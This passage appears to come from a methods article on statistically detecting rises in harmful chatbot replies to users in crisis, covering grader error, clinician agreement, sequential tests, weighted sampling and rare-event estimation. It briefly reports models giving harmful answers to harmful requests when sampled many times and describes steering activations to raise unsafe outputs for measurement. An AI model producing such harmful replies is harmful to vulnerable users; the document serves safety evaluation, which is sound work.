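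Even the best estimator would save clinicians little work on the invented service. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that a grader reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between its labels and the true ones. For this service, the reduction is about 15% in the control arm and, if failures are 50% more common in the test arm, about 21% there. Even with unlimited graded traffic, clinicians would have to review about 167,000 users per arm instead of 206,000.

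Reviewing a few hundred flags is enough because the failures are concentrated there, whereas a random sample consists almost entirely of people who discussed nothing dangerous. But the developer then has to assume, or check separately, that the grader's sensitivity is the same for both models.

### How far clinicians agree

These corrections assume the clinicians' labels are correct. Lee and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, supposing that reviewers either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed protocol. When clinicians working with OpenAI rated replies about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time, which the company called fair reliability. Raw agreement can be high by chance. Two clinicians who each rated a random 80% of replies as desirable would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

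In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found even less agreement among three psychiatrists who rated 360 replies from four language models. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 depending on which quality of the replies they were rating, below the common minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that the disagreements came from different priorities rather than carelessness: one psychiatrist put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave more weight to culture. Some raters were consistently harsher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, so averaging more ratings from the same people would not remove the differences.

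Clinicians may agree more when the question is narrower. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists used a written four-level scale to rate the suicide risk in users' posts. Their weighted kappa, another measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, was between 0.94 and 0.96. But they rated only 20 posts together, and judging how much danger a person is in may be easier than judging how a chatbot should have replied. A developer could similarly replace "was this reply safe?" with specific questions, such as whether the reply endorsed a delusion or gave information about a method of suicide.

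Mistakes by clinicians matter because clinicians review so many false flags, about 258 in each arm of 258,000 users. If they wrongly confirm 10% of these in both arms, the confirmed counts become about 88 in the control arm and 119 in the test arm, and a true 50% rise looks like 35%. If they wrongly confirm 12% in the test arm only, perhaps because they distrust the new model, two identical models will appear to differ by 50%.

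### A checking procedure

Before the rollout, the developer should write down what counts as a failure and freeze the grader, including its underlying model, its prompt and the score at which it flags a reply. The developer also needs to set aside some human labels and not use them to improve the grader. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same labels to build a predictor and to correct its errors makes the errors look too small and the confidence intervals too narrow.

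The same version of the whole pipeline then has to grade both arms. If an engineer improves the grader's prompt halfway through, the developer should regrade the earlier conversations. Williams and colleagues froze their grader prompts before release and ran the same measurements on real traffic afterwards. OpenAI's graders had changed since the original GPT-5 system card, so comparisons with later models used recomputed GPT-5 scores. Freezing the grader prevents changes over time but can't ensure that it treats both models alike, so the human review is still necessary.

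Reviewers should receive cases from both arms in random order, with some unflagged cases mixed in. They should not see the model's name or the grader's verdict. The developer should assign cases to reviewers at random. If a lenient psychiatrist who fails 20% of crisis replies reviewed the control arm and a stricter one who fails 30% reviewed the test arm, the test arm's failure rate would appear 50% higher even if the models were identical. Two reviewers could judge each case independently, with a third settling disagreements. Blinding can fail because an experienced reviewer may recognize a model by its style.

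Finally, the confidence interval for the rate ratio has to include uncertainty about the labels. Suppose clinicians confirm 62 failures in the control arm and 93 in the test arm. The ratio is 1.5, with a 95% interval from 1.09 to 2.07 if the grader's sensitivity is exactly the same for both models. If the developer has estimated each sensitivity at 80% from 100 known failures per model, the interval widens to between 1.06 and 2.13. With only ten known failures per model, it widens to between about 0.84 and 2.68, and the developer can no longer rule out that the new model is better.

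For more complicated designs, a bootstrap can do this calculation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used one in a study of scientific peer review, where a language model judged whether two reviewers had made similar points. Each of 10,000 repetitions drew a new sample of papers and new values for the language model's sensitivity and specificity, based on the number of cases used to estimate them. A chatbot developer could extend the bootstrap over users in the same way, drawing separate error rates for each arm. The study measured the language model's error rates on comparisons involving AI reviewers and had to assume that they also held for comparisons between humans. Similarly, a developer who measured a grader's errors only on the old chatbot's replies would have to assume, without testing it, that the error rates were the same for the new chatbot's replies.

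*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds this uncertainty into a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. The less certain the grader's error rates are, the smaller the share of flagged responses must be for the model to pass. In the paper's simulations with 100 human labels, every practical method had less power than an ideal test given the exact error rates. Those simulations used a limit of 25%, so a developer testing for failures at 0.03% can expect to lose much more power with the same number of labels.

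## Checking results during the rollout without raising false alarms

The sample sizes so far are for a single test, which the developer runs after reaching a preset number of users or failures. If the new model is much worse, waiting until then allows many more failures. At a 1% stage on the service with 10 million weekly users, a model that failed five times as often would cause about 17 extra failures on its first day and 120 in a full week.

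Lindon and Malek point out that careful planning makes this worse. A developer who wants to catch small rises plans a long test, and the longer the test, the later it shows a large rise. Checking the results every day would show a large rise sooner, but an ordinary 5% test is not designed for daily checks.

### What repeated looks do to the false-alarm rate

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single look at the data. Each further look raises the overall chance of a false alarm, but by less than a separate test on new data would, because it includes all the earlier data. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) reported that a two-sided 5% test gives a false alarm about 14% of the time when repeated at five equally spaced looks, and about 19% at ten. For the one-sided test used here, the figures are about 13% and 17%.

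The chance of a false alarm rises with repeated checks, and a developer who kept checking forever would be certain to get one eventually. Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 software tests at Netflix in which the two versions were identical, and checked for a difference at the 5% significance level after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per arm. Two standard statistical tests gave false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 simulations.

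This can happen without anyone being dishonest. In a survey of 2,000 psychologists, cited by Lindon and colleagues in their paper on regression adjustment, about 60% admitted to collecting more data after checking whether their results were significant. A team with a live dashboard of crisis failures will look at it, and probably should, so it needs a test that accounts for repeated checks.

### Planned looks and alpha spending

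A group-sequential test has a planned number of looks at the data, each with a stricter threshold than a single look would need, so that the total chance of a false alarm is 5%. Suppose the arms are equal in size and the developer plans to look after every 32 failures, up to 160. If the models are identical, the test arm's lead over the control arm after *N* failures has a standard deviation of √*N*. The table shows roughly how large a lead triggers an alarm, calculated using the normal approximation.

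| Failures so far | Ordinary 5% test | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 9 | 12 | 22 |
| 64 | 13 | 17 | 22 |
| 96 | 16 | 21 | 22 |
| 128 | 19 | 24 | 22 |
| 160 | 21 | 27 | 22 |

Pocock's 1977 boundary requires a lead of 2.12 standard deviations at every look instead of 1.645. O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 boundary requires a fixed lead in number of failures at every look, so it is very strict early and almost as lenient as an ordinary test at the end. If the new model's failure rate has tripled, the test arm should lead by about 16 after the first 32 failures. That lead would usually cross Pocock's boundary, but it would usually not cross O'Brien and Fleming's until the second look.

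Failures occur at unpredictable times, so the developer may not be able to check the results after exactly 32 of them. Alpha spending, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983, allows for this. The developer decides in advance how much of the 5% false-alarm probability the test may have used by the time it has collected any given share of the planned failures, and calculates each threshold at the time of the check.

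For example, the developer might plan for 160 failures and allocate the 5% chance of a false alarm in proportion to the number collected. If the first look comes after 40 failures, a quarter of the total, that look may use up to 1.25%. With identical models, the chance that at least 27 of the 40 failures are in the test arm is 1.9%, which is too high. The chance of at least 28 is 0.8%, so the threshold is 28. If the second look comes after 90 failures, the cumulative limit is 2.8%, of which the first look used 0.8%. That leaves at most 2.0% for the chance that identical models pass the first look and fail the second. The lowest threshold that meets this limit is 55 of the 90.

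This method assumes that the developer sets the maximum number of failures in advance and does not time the looks according to the results. Adding a look on Wednesday because of a worrying lead on Tuesday breaks the second condition. Lindon and Malek also object that group-sequential tests don't allow the developer to collect more data after the final look, even if the result is borderline after 160 failures.

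The extra checks add little to the amount of data needed. To detect a 50% rise with 80% power, the O'Brien–Fleming design needs at most about 160 failures and the Pocock design about 190, compared with 153 for a single test. If the rise is real, both designs stop after about 120 failures on average.

### Wald's test, one failure at a time

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, compares two specific hypotheses after every failure. As in the conditional binomial test, the hypotheses concern the chance that a failure comes from the test arm. This chance is 50% if the two models fail equally often and 60% if the new model fails 50% more often.

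The test keeps a running score, which starts at zero. It is the logarithm of how much more probable the observed sequence is under the second hypothesis than under the first. Each failure in the test arm adds

ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182,

and each failure in the control arm adds

ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.223.

The developer stops and reports a rise if the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α), which is ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77. If the score falls to ln(β/(1 − α)) = ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56, the developer stops and concludes that there is no such rise. The test continues while the score is between these limits. If the first 16 failures were all in the test arm, they would trigger an alarm. If the first seven were all in the control arm, they would clear the new model. With 20 failures in the control arm, an alarm would require 40 in the test arm.

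The average length of the test, in failures, is the score's average final value divided by its average change per failure. If the rise is real, each failure changes the score by 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 = 0.0201 on average. The score ends at 2.77 in 80% of tests and at −1.56 in the other 20%, so its average final value is 1.91, and the average length is about 95 failures. If there is no rise, the average change is −0.0204 and the average final value is −1.34, which gives about 66 failures. Both figures would be a few failures higher if they allowed for overshoot, the small amount by which the score passes a limit on the last failure.

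| Design | Maximum failures | Average if failures rise 50% | Average if there is no rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the end | 153 | 153 | 153 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, five looks | 160 | 123 | 159 |
| Pocock, five looks | 190 | 120 | 185 |
| Wald's test | none | 95 | 66 |

With 206,000 users per arm, it takes a little over four days to record 95 failures. By then, the new model would have caused about 19 extra failures, compared with 31 by the end of the single test. A developer who would rather pause a harmless release than miss a rise could swap the two error rates. The test would then need an average of about 67 failures if the rise is real and 93 if there is none.

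Wald's test has no maximum length, so it can by chance run well past 153 failures. It is also tuned to a single rate ratio. If the true rise is 22%, the score has no tendency to move in either direction, and the test raises an alarm only about 36% of the time. If the failure rate triples, the test takes about 34 failures to raise an alarm, whereas a version designed for a tripling would take about 15. *A Modified Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Pramanik, Johnson and Bhattacharya, 2018) modifies the test to reduce the average sample size for a given significance level and power, including for binomial data like these.

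### Confidence sequences for counts

With a confidence sequence, the developer doesn't have to choose a single ratio in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of confidence intervals, updated after every failure, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The developer can check the results at any time, stop for any reason, and continue after a borderline result.

Lindon and Malek's version for counts also uses only the arm in which each failure occurs. Instead of one alternative hypothesis, it averages over many possible values of the test arm's share, with weights that the developer chooses. With equal arms and equal weight on every share from 0 to 1, the evidence against identical models after *t* failures in the test arm and *c* in the control arm is

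*E* = 2^(*t*+*c*) × *t*! *c*! / (*t* + *c* + 1)!.

If the models are identical, *E* behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on fair coin tosses. No betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in 20. The developer can therefore raise an alarm as soon as *E* reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% however often anyone checks. To get the confidence sequence, the developer repeats the calculation for every other possible share and keeps the shares with evidence against them below 20. Each remaining share corresponds to a rate ratio.

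This test reacts faster than Wald's test to extreme results but much more slowly to moderate rises. Eight consecutive failures in the test arm give *E* = 28 and raise an alarm, while Wald's test would need 16. If exactly 60% of failures are in the test arm, Wald's score reaches its upper limit after about 140 failures, but *E* does not reach 20 until about 280.

Confidence sequences also give wider intervals. With 93 failures against 62, the ordinary 95% interval for the rate ratio runs from 1.09 to 2.07, while the confidence sequence gives 0.88 to 2.59. Part of the extra width comes from spreading the weight over implausibly large effects, and Lindon and Malek suggest concentrating it near equality when large differences are unlikely. The rest comes from allowing the results to be checked at any time.

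The method assumes that failures are independent, and its interval also assumes that the rate ratio stays constant. The overall number of crises may rise and fall as long as it does so in both arms. In one of Lindon and Malek's examples, an experiment on a streaming company's sign-up page, the sign-up rate clearly changed over time, but the ratio between the two versions appeared stable. The company could have chosen the better version after about one week instead of nine.

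### Netflix's tests and their detection times

Netflix has used sequential tests for software releases. In the canary tests that Lindon and colleagues describe, a small random group of users gets the new version of the application first, while a control group keeps the old one. The method compares the whole distribution of a measurement between the groups, not only the average, because a release can make the worst cases worse without changing the average. It raises an alarm when the confidence bands around the two distributions separate.

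One test measured how long a title takes to start after the user presses play. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the method detected a slowdown after about 65 seconds. By 100 seconds, the developers could say that the median delay had increased by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In the other test, a bug stopped titles from playing on several kinds of device. The method tracked the times of successful starts and detected the drop after 11.08 seconds. The older approach of running a single test at a fixed time would have taken 30 minutes or more in both cases.

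Netflix could detect these problems in seconds because users start titles constantly. A 1% test arm of the 10-million-user service would have only about four crisis failures a day, so checking every second would help very little.

Lindon and colleagues note that slowly accumulating counts, such as starts on a rarely used device, take longer to test. Their method for counts also assumes that the distribution of waiting times between events stays the same, which is reasonable over a minute but doubtful over several days of changing use. When use changes, they suggest testing each arm's share of the events, which is the better choice for crisis failures.

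### What vaccine surveillance does with rare events

Vaccine safety monitoring is a closer precedent. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health plans, checks medical records for rare side effects while people are still receiving a new vaccine. It often uses the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, which Kulldorff and colleagues published in 2011. An early study, *Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events*, applied the test weekly to data on a new meningococcal vaccine from eight health plans.

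Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, explain that Wald's test is very sensitive to the choice of alternative. MaxSPRT instead uses whichever increased risk fits the data best at each look. If the analysts expected μ cases by now and have seen *c*, with *c* larger than μ, the score is

(μ − *c*) + *c* ln(*c*/μ).

Monitoring signals a problem if the score reaches a critical value, and stops without a signal once the expected number of cases reaches a preset maximum. For a maximum of 50 expected cases and a 5% false-alarm rate, the critical value is 3.82.

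One of the first trials of sequential testing in the Datalink assessed the risk of intussusception after rotavirus vaccination. Intussusception is a rare and dangerous blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes how Davis and colleagues used Wald's test on the Datalink's records. In an invented example using MaxSPRT, three cases when only 0.3 were expected would give a score of −2.7 + 3 ln 10 = 4.2, enough for a signal.

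The basic test can signal after one or two cases if they come early enough, but few people would want to suspend a vaccine over so few. Kulldorff and Silva calculate the effect of requiring at least three cases before a signal. The critical value can then be lower, at 3.54, because the first two cases can no longer trigger a false alarm. For a 50% rise in risk, power increases from 80% to 83%, and the average signal comes slightly sooner.

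Their results apply directly to the 1% stage on the service with 10 million users, because the control arm is 99 times larger than the test arm and gives a good estimate of the expected number of failures. The table uses their exact averages for a minimum of three failures and a maximum of 50 expected failures. It assumes that grading is immediate and failures arrive at a steady rate (arithmetic).

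| Rate ratio | Average time to an alarm | Extra failures by then | Extra failures in a full week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.6 days | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 2 days | 8 | 30 |
| 3 | 15 hours | 5 | 60 |
| 4 | 8 hours | 4 | 90 |
| 10 | 2 hours | 3 | 270 |

The averages include only tests that raise an alarm, so for a ratio of 1.5 they leave out the 17% that miss the rise. The drawback of this speed is that a test that raises no alarm lasts almost 12 days, compared with about eight for a single test with 80% power.

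Kulldorff and Silva argue that this tradeoff is worthwhile in surveillance. In a clinical trial, a late signal affects only the participants, and recruiting more of them is expensive. Once a vaccine is in general use, each week of delay affects everyone who receives it, while extending the surveillance costs little. A staged rollout is somewhere between the two. At the 1% stage, only the test arm is exposed to the new model, but a long test delays any improvement for everyone else.

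The method has a reasonable record of detecting known problems. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* reports a study of about eight million insurance members in which MaxSPRT detected the established risks of four of five drugs and gave no signal for two drugs included as negative controls. However, seven drugs are too few to measure a false-alarm rate.

Critics of the method mostly object to the planning it requires. According to *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, analysts have to compute the critical value beforehand from the number of looks and the expected sample size at each. OHDSI (2024), a health-data research network, calls the need for a fixed analysis plan "very inconvenient".

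Vaccine researchers usually can't randomize, so they often compare adverse event rates among new recipients with past rates. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early check in which an older whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its gentler replacement, the opposite of what earlier studies had suggested. The result came from a strong trend over time in recorded seizures, which probably reflected improved data collection. A sequential test would not have corrected this, but a randomized control arm would have, and chatbot developers can use one.

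### Delayed grading and repeat failures

A chatbot developer has to add grading time to the alarm times in the table. If the new model fails four times as often and clinicians take two days to confirm each flag, about 26 further failures occur in the test arm while the developer waits for confirmation, six times as many as the test needs to raise an alarm. In that case, hiring more reviewers would protect more users than choosing a better test.

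Leite (2018) reviewed 31 near-real-time vaccine surveillance systems and warned that late data may make such a system impractical. In a chatbot rollout, if clinicians finish the test arm's cases first, that arm may appear to have more harm in a sequential test only because the control arm has a backlog. Kulldorff and Silva deal with a similar delay by grouping cases according to when the patient received the drug and counting them only after the period in which a side effect could appear has ended. The developer could likewise include only conversations from days that reviewers have completed in both arms.

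Reviewers sometimes change a verdict after the test has used it. In *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, Silva and Maro (2026) simulated surveillance in which some counted cases later turned out not to be real. With an expected rate known in advance, one such case raised the false-alarm rate from about 5% to 8.5%, and three raised it to 17%. They propose deciding beforehand how many mistaken cases to tolerate and raising the thresholds accordingly. When no mistakes occurred, allowing for three made the test take 46% longer on average to detect a doubled risk. A developer whose grader produces four false flags for every real one would do much better to wait for the clinicians' verdict before counting a case.

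The developer could still run a second, faster test on the unreviewed flags. With the pipeline described earlier, a fivefold rise in failures would increase flags by about 77%, which MaxSPRT would probably detect within a day. After an alarm, the developer would send the flags to clinicians immediately. If either test can halt the rollout, the developer has to split the 5% false-alarm probability between them, and a change in the new model's style could set off the faster test even if failures haven't risen.

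Repeat failures from the same user are more likely to cause a false alarm in a sequential test than in a single one, because a cluster can trigger the alarm at any check. In Wald's test, a user in the test arm with seven failed replies would add 7 × 0.182 = 1.28 to the score if every reply counted, almost half the distance to an alarm. Three such users in a row would trigger it. The simplest protection is to count only the first failed reply each user receives during the whole test. Counting user-weeks would instead treat failures that one user meets in different weeks as new evidence each time.

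### Stopping for harm and stopping because nothing has appeared

A sequential test can stop because failures have increased or because no increase has appeared, and the second result needs much more caution. If Wald's test stops after 67 failures without finding an increase, 33 of them are in the test arm and 34 in the control arm. An ordinary 95% interval for the rate ratio then runs from about 0.60 to 1.57, so the data are still compatible with a 50% rise, and the test was designed with a 20% chance of missing a rise that large.

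The test may also finish too soon. With 206,000 users per arm and no rise, 66 failures arrive in less than four days, before the test has covered a weekend or many long conversations with the new model. The developer can act on an alarm at any time, at least by pausing the rollout, but should wait until the planned observation window ends before expanding it, even if the test reaches the lower limit sooner.

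Netflix's rule is stricter than Wald's because it passes a release only when the confidence bands show that any difference is smaller than a tolerance the developer has chosen. For crisis failures, a confidence sequence with equal weight on every share would need about 270 evenly divided failures to rule out a 50% rise, four times as many as Wald's test needs on average to clear the model. An early stage is likely to end with neither an alarm nor a pass.

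### Why the first estimate after an alarm is too high

An alarm usually comes when chance has widened the gap between the test and control arms, so the estimate at that moment tends to exaggerate the harm. With Wald's test, the time of the alarm almost determines the estimate. An alarm after 29 failures requires 23 in the test arm and 6 in the control arm, a rate ratio of 3.8. After 96 failures the split is 60 to 36, a ratio of 1.67, and after 154 it is 92 to 62, a ratio of 1.48. If the true ratio is 1.5, a developer whose alarm comes after 29 failures will report that failures have nearly quadrupled.

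The alarm is still valid, because the false-alarm rate accounts for early stopping. But the estimate is unreliable for judging how many people the model would have harmed or whether a later fix worked. If the model has a ratio of 1.5 in a separate test after the fix, that may look like a large improvement on 3.8 even if the fix had no effect.

A confidence sequence gives a valid range at the moment of stopping, although it will be wide. Conversations that were still waiting for review when the alarm came can provide a separate estimate. Their grades did not affect the decision to stop, so this estimate is not exaggerated by stopping at an alarm. The developer should therefore finish grading both arms even after withdrawing the model.

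## Testing with selected or replayed conversations

A sequential test can shorten a rollout, but it still relies on failures that happen to real users. It also requires screening many conversations about ordinary topics, such as recipes and homework. A developer can grade fewer conversations by selecting only those that show signs of a crisis. Running the new model on past conversations before release also lets the developer find failures without exposing users to them.

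### Grading only the crisis conversations

The invented service's old model fails 20% of users in crisis, and a 50% rise would bring that to 30%. For rates this high, the variance of a yes-or-no result is *p*(1 − *p*) rather than *p*, so the number of crisis users needed in each arm is

6.18 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 229.

At five minutes per user, clinicians could read and grade the conversations of all 458 crisis users in about 38 hours. Doing the same for everyone in two arms of 206,000 users each would take more than 34,000 hours.

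Only 0.15% of users are in crisis in a given week, however, so finding 229 of them takes 229/0.0015, or about 153,000 users per arm. **Grading falls almost nine-hundredfold, but the number of people exposed to the new model falls by only a quarter.** Exposure falls because dividing failures by the number of users in crisis removes a source of noise. Two arms of 206,000 users would each contain about 309 users in crisis, but the two counts typically differ by about 25 by chance. The reduction in exposure nearly disappears if failures are rare even among people in crisis. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% in their failure rate would take 2.01 million users per arm instead of 2.06 million.

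These figures assume a perfect screen. If the screen finds 90% of users in crisis, the test needs about 170,000 users per arm. If it also forwards 1% of all users, it passes on 1,700 per arm, and the 229 who are in crisis still have to be identified among them.

Missed crises are a bigger problem if they differ from the ones the screen finds. In an arm of 100,000 users, the screen would find 135 of the 150 in crisis and miss 15, perhaps because those people only hinted at their plans. Hints are also hard for a chatbot to recognize. Suppose the new model fails all 15, while the old model would have failed three, and nothing else changes. Total failures rise from 30 to 42, an increase of 40%, but the test on screened conversations shows no change. The test also can't detect whether a model causes more crises, because it measures a rate per crisis conversation.

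### Weighting a sample that favours risky conversations

To cover what the screen misses, the developer can also grade some of the users it rejected. Stratified sampling divides users into groups, samples each group at its own rate, and combines the results as

*p* = Σ *W*ₕ × (*f*ₕ / *n*ₕ),

where *W*ₕ is a group's share of all users, *n*ₕ the number graded in it and *f*ₕ the number of failures found. Suppose the screen forwards 1% of users, and they account for 90% of failures. Their failure rate is then 2.7%, and the rate among everyone else is about 0.003%. With enough traffic to grade 10,000 users in any combination, the estimate has the following chance error (arithmetic):

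| Forwarded users graded | Other users graded | Standard error, as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,900 | 57% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 27% |
| 2,300 | 7,700 | 24% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 5%, but always 10% too low |

The third row is the best allocation that still covers everyone. It assigns more than three quarters of the grading to the group where failures are very rare, because that group would produce 92% of the variance under an equal split, despite containing a tenth of the failures.

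Each failure found among the 5,000 other users adds 0.99/5,000, or about 0.02 percentage points, to the estimated rate, which is two thirds of the baseline. There is an 86% chance of finding none. If two identical models are tested this way, about a quarter of comparisons will find such a failure in only one arm, and in those comparisons the models will typically appear to differ by about 70%. When the sample contains no such failure, the usual formula gives a standard error of 8% of the baseline instead of 27%, because it treats a group with no observed failures as a group with no risk.

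Importance sampling extends the idea from groups to individual items, with the same inverse weights as the two-phase reviews by clinicians. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run daily at Pinterest for more than a year. It estimates the share of views that went to content breaking a policy. An item's chance of selection is proportional to

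*C*^ν × (*s*^γ + ε),

where *C* is its number of views and *s* a risk score from another model. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the choice, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant ε gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection, which the weighting requires.

Pinterest uses the risk score only to choose which items to check, not to label them, so a worse risk model should widen the confidence interval without biasing the estimate. Dobi and colleagues also look for estimates that depend on a few violations with very large weights. When an alert fires, the system labels the sample again and sends the most influential violations to experts before anyone accepts the change as real. A chatbot developer would need the same check, since one mislabelled reply from a low-risk conversation could carry enough weight to look like a regression.

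Weighted sampling reduces the amount of grading but not the number of users each arm needs. With the best split, the developer would grade about 34,000 users per arm to match the precision of grading all 206,000. But about 7,900 of them would have to come from the 1% of users whom the screen forwards, so each arm would need almost 790,000 users.

### Estimating rare replies to the same message

A chatbot can answer the same message safely a thousand times and then answer it harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around their safeguards. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most probable next word. When it generated 10,000 varied replies to each request, 74% of the requests received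 at least one harmful reply.

To estimate such probabilities with less sampling, Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the replies themselves. They compared a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and added the difference to the model while it was writing, which made unsafe replies more common. If *q*(*x*) is the altered model's probability of writing reply *x*, *p*(*x*) is the original model's, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* replies is

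(1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*).

Suppose the original model writes a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, and the altered model once in ten. In 500 attempts, the original model would probably never write it, while the altered model would write it about 50 times. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001, which is the original model's true rate.

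The estimate is right on average only if the altered model can produce every harmful reply that the original can. Mixing in some of the original model guarantees this, but the estimate can still be inaccurate. If the altered model fails by giving dangerous instructions, while the original more often fails by agreeing with a delusion, the sample may contain no examples of the original's more common failure. Any that do appear will have large weights, as do failures among users the screen rejected.

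In tests, the method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needs access to the model's weights. The validation used single messages, non-reasoning models and automated judges. Results varied greatly with wording. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply was five in a trillion, but a paraphrase raised it to 0.15%. An accurate probability for one message may therefore be a poor guide to the risk for other people in the same situation.

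Related methods have their own restrictions. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly cut off a story and regenerated the ending, favouring versions with a chosen rare property. They combined runs with different strengths of bias to recover the property's probability without the bias, a physics technique called umbrella sampling. They tested this on a very small model that writes children's stories, where the rare property was difficult prose. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) varies the input instead, but estimates only the probability that a particular token comes next. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) keeps the original model and shifts computing effort towards promising partial replies. It notes that ordinary sampling may need around a million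 replies for an event with a probability of one in 100,000.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's replies, so an outsider could test a commercial chatbot this way. They define a series of increasingly severe events, estimate the probability of reaching each from the one before, and multiply these probabilities together. For example, three steps with a probability of 10% each give an overall probability of one in a thousand. They used the method to study excessively long and repetitive replies to artificially generated prompts, and they warn that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

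Anthropic's earlier paper *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (2025) extrapolated from small tests to large deployments. The researchers estimated each query's probability of producing a harmful reply and focused on the riskiest queries. The highest risk grew with the number of queries according to a power law, so a curve fitted to about 900 queries could forecast the highest risk among 90,000. For dangerous information, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That may be accurate enough to warn that some query will eventually defeat the safeguards. But a forecast that may be ten times too high or too low can't detect a 50% rise, and the riskiest query's probability of harm doesn't measure the share of users harmed.

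### How large a fixed benchmark would have to be

Most developers still compare models on fixed sets of test prompts. Kaur calculated that detecting a halving of a 1% harm rate takes about 3,700 prompts per model. In Kaur's simulations of eight widely used test suites, the power to detect that change ranged from 15% for XSTest (250 prompts) to 59% for a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. AdvBench (520 prompts) had 23%. Kaur assumed the same 1% rate for all eight suites, so these figures reflect their sizes rather than their quality.

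A test with no failures is also weak evidence of a lower harm rate when failures are rare. If the harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, finding no failures in 520 prompts reduces the odds of the higher rate by only 23%. Many benchmark prompts are variations of one another. If they come in groups of 25 similar prompts, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

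Harder prompts reduce the sample size a test needs. If the old model fails on 20% of the prompts, about 155 per model are enough to detect a halving of the failure rate. If it fails on only 0.03%, the test needs about 124,000 per model. But results from hard prompts can't be applied directly to ordinary use. Kaur found that prompts in two leading benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries, and points out that a test with no failures sets no upper limit on harm in deployment without an assumption linking the two. Kaur compared the benchmarks with ordinary queries, so the finding does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attempts at misuse.

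### Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to test an unreleased model on the natural mix of conversations. The developer draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, deletes everything after each message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders with fixed prompts count the known kinds. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast rate for that kind. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real traffic to check the forecasts.

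Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5 models, covering August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 behaviours, including unsafe help with self-harm and the reinforcement of delusions. They used only conversations from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and excluded temporary chats and conversations with attachments. People may well prefer temporary chats for talking about suicide, so the sample could under-represent the conversations that matter most here.

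For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release. They improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts on April 20, but nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day. The final forecasts were therefore blind to the outcomes but not made entirely in advance. The analyses of the three earlier models were retrospective.

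The method was good at predicting the direction of large changes. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's existing test of hard prompts, which come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Across three model changes and nine kinds of disallowed content, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of 27 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the hard prompts in 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they produced no violations from either the old or the new model and so predicted no direction. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16. The self-harm rate never changed by a factor of 1.5, so the 12 successes include no rise of the kind that the invented service wants to detect.

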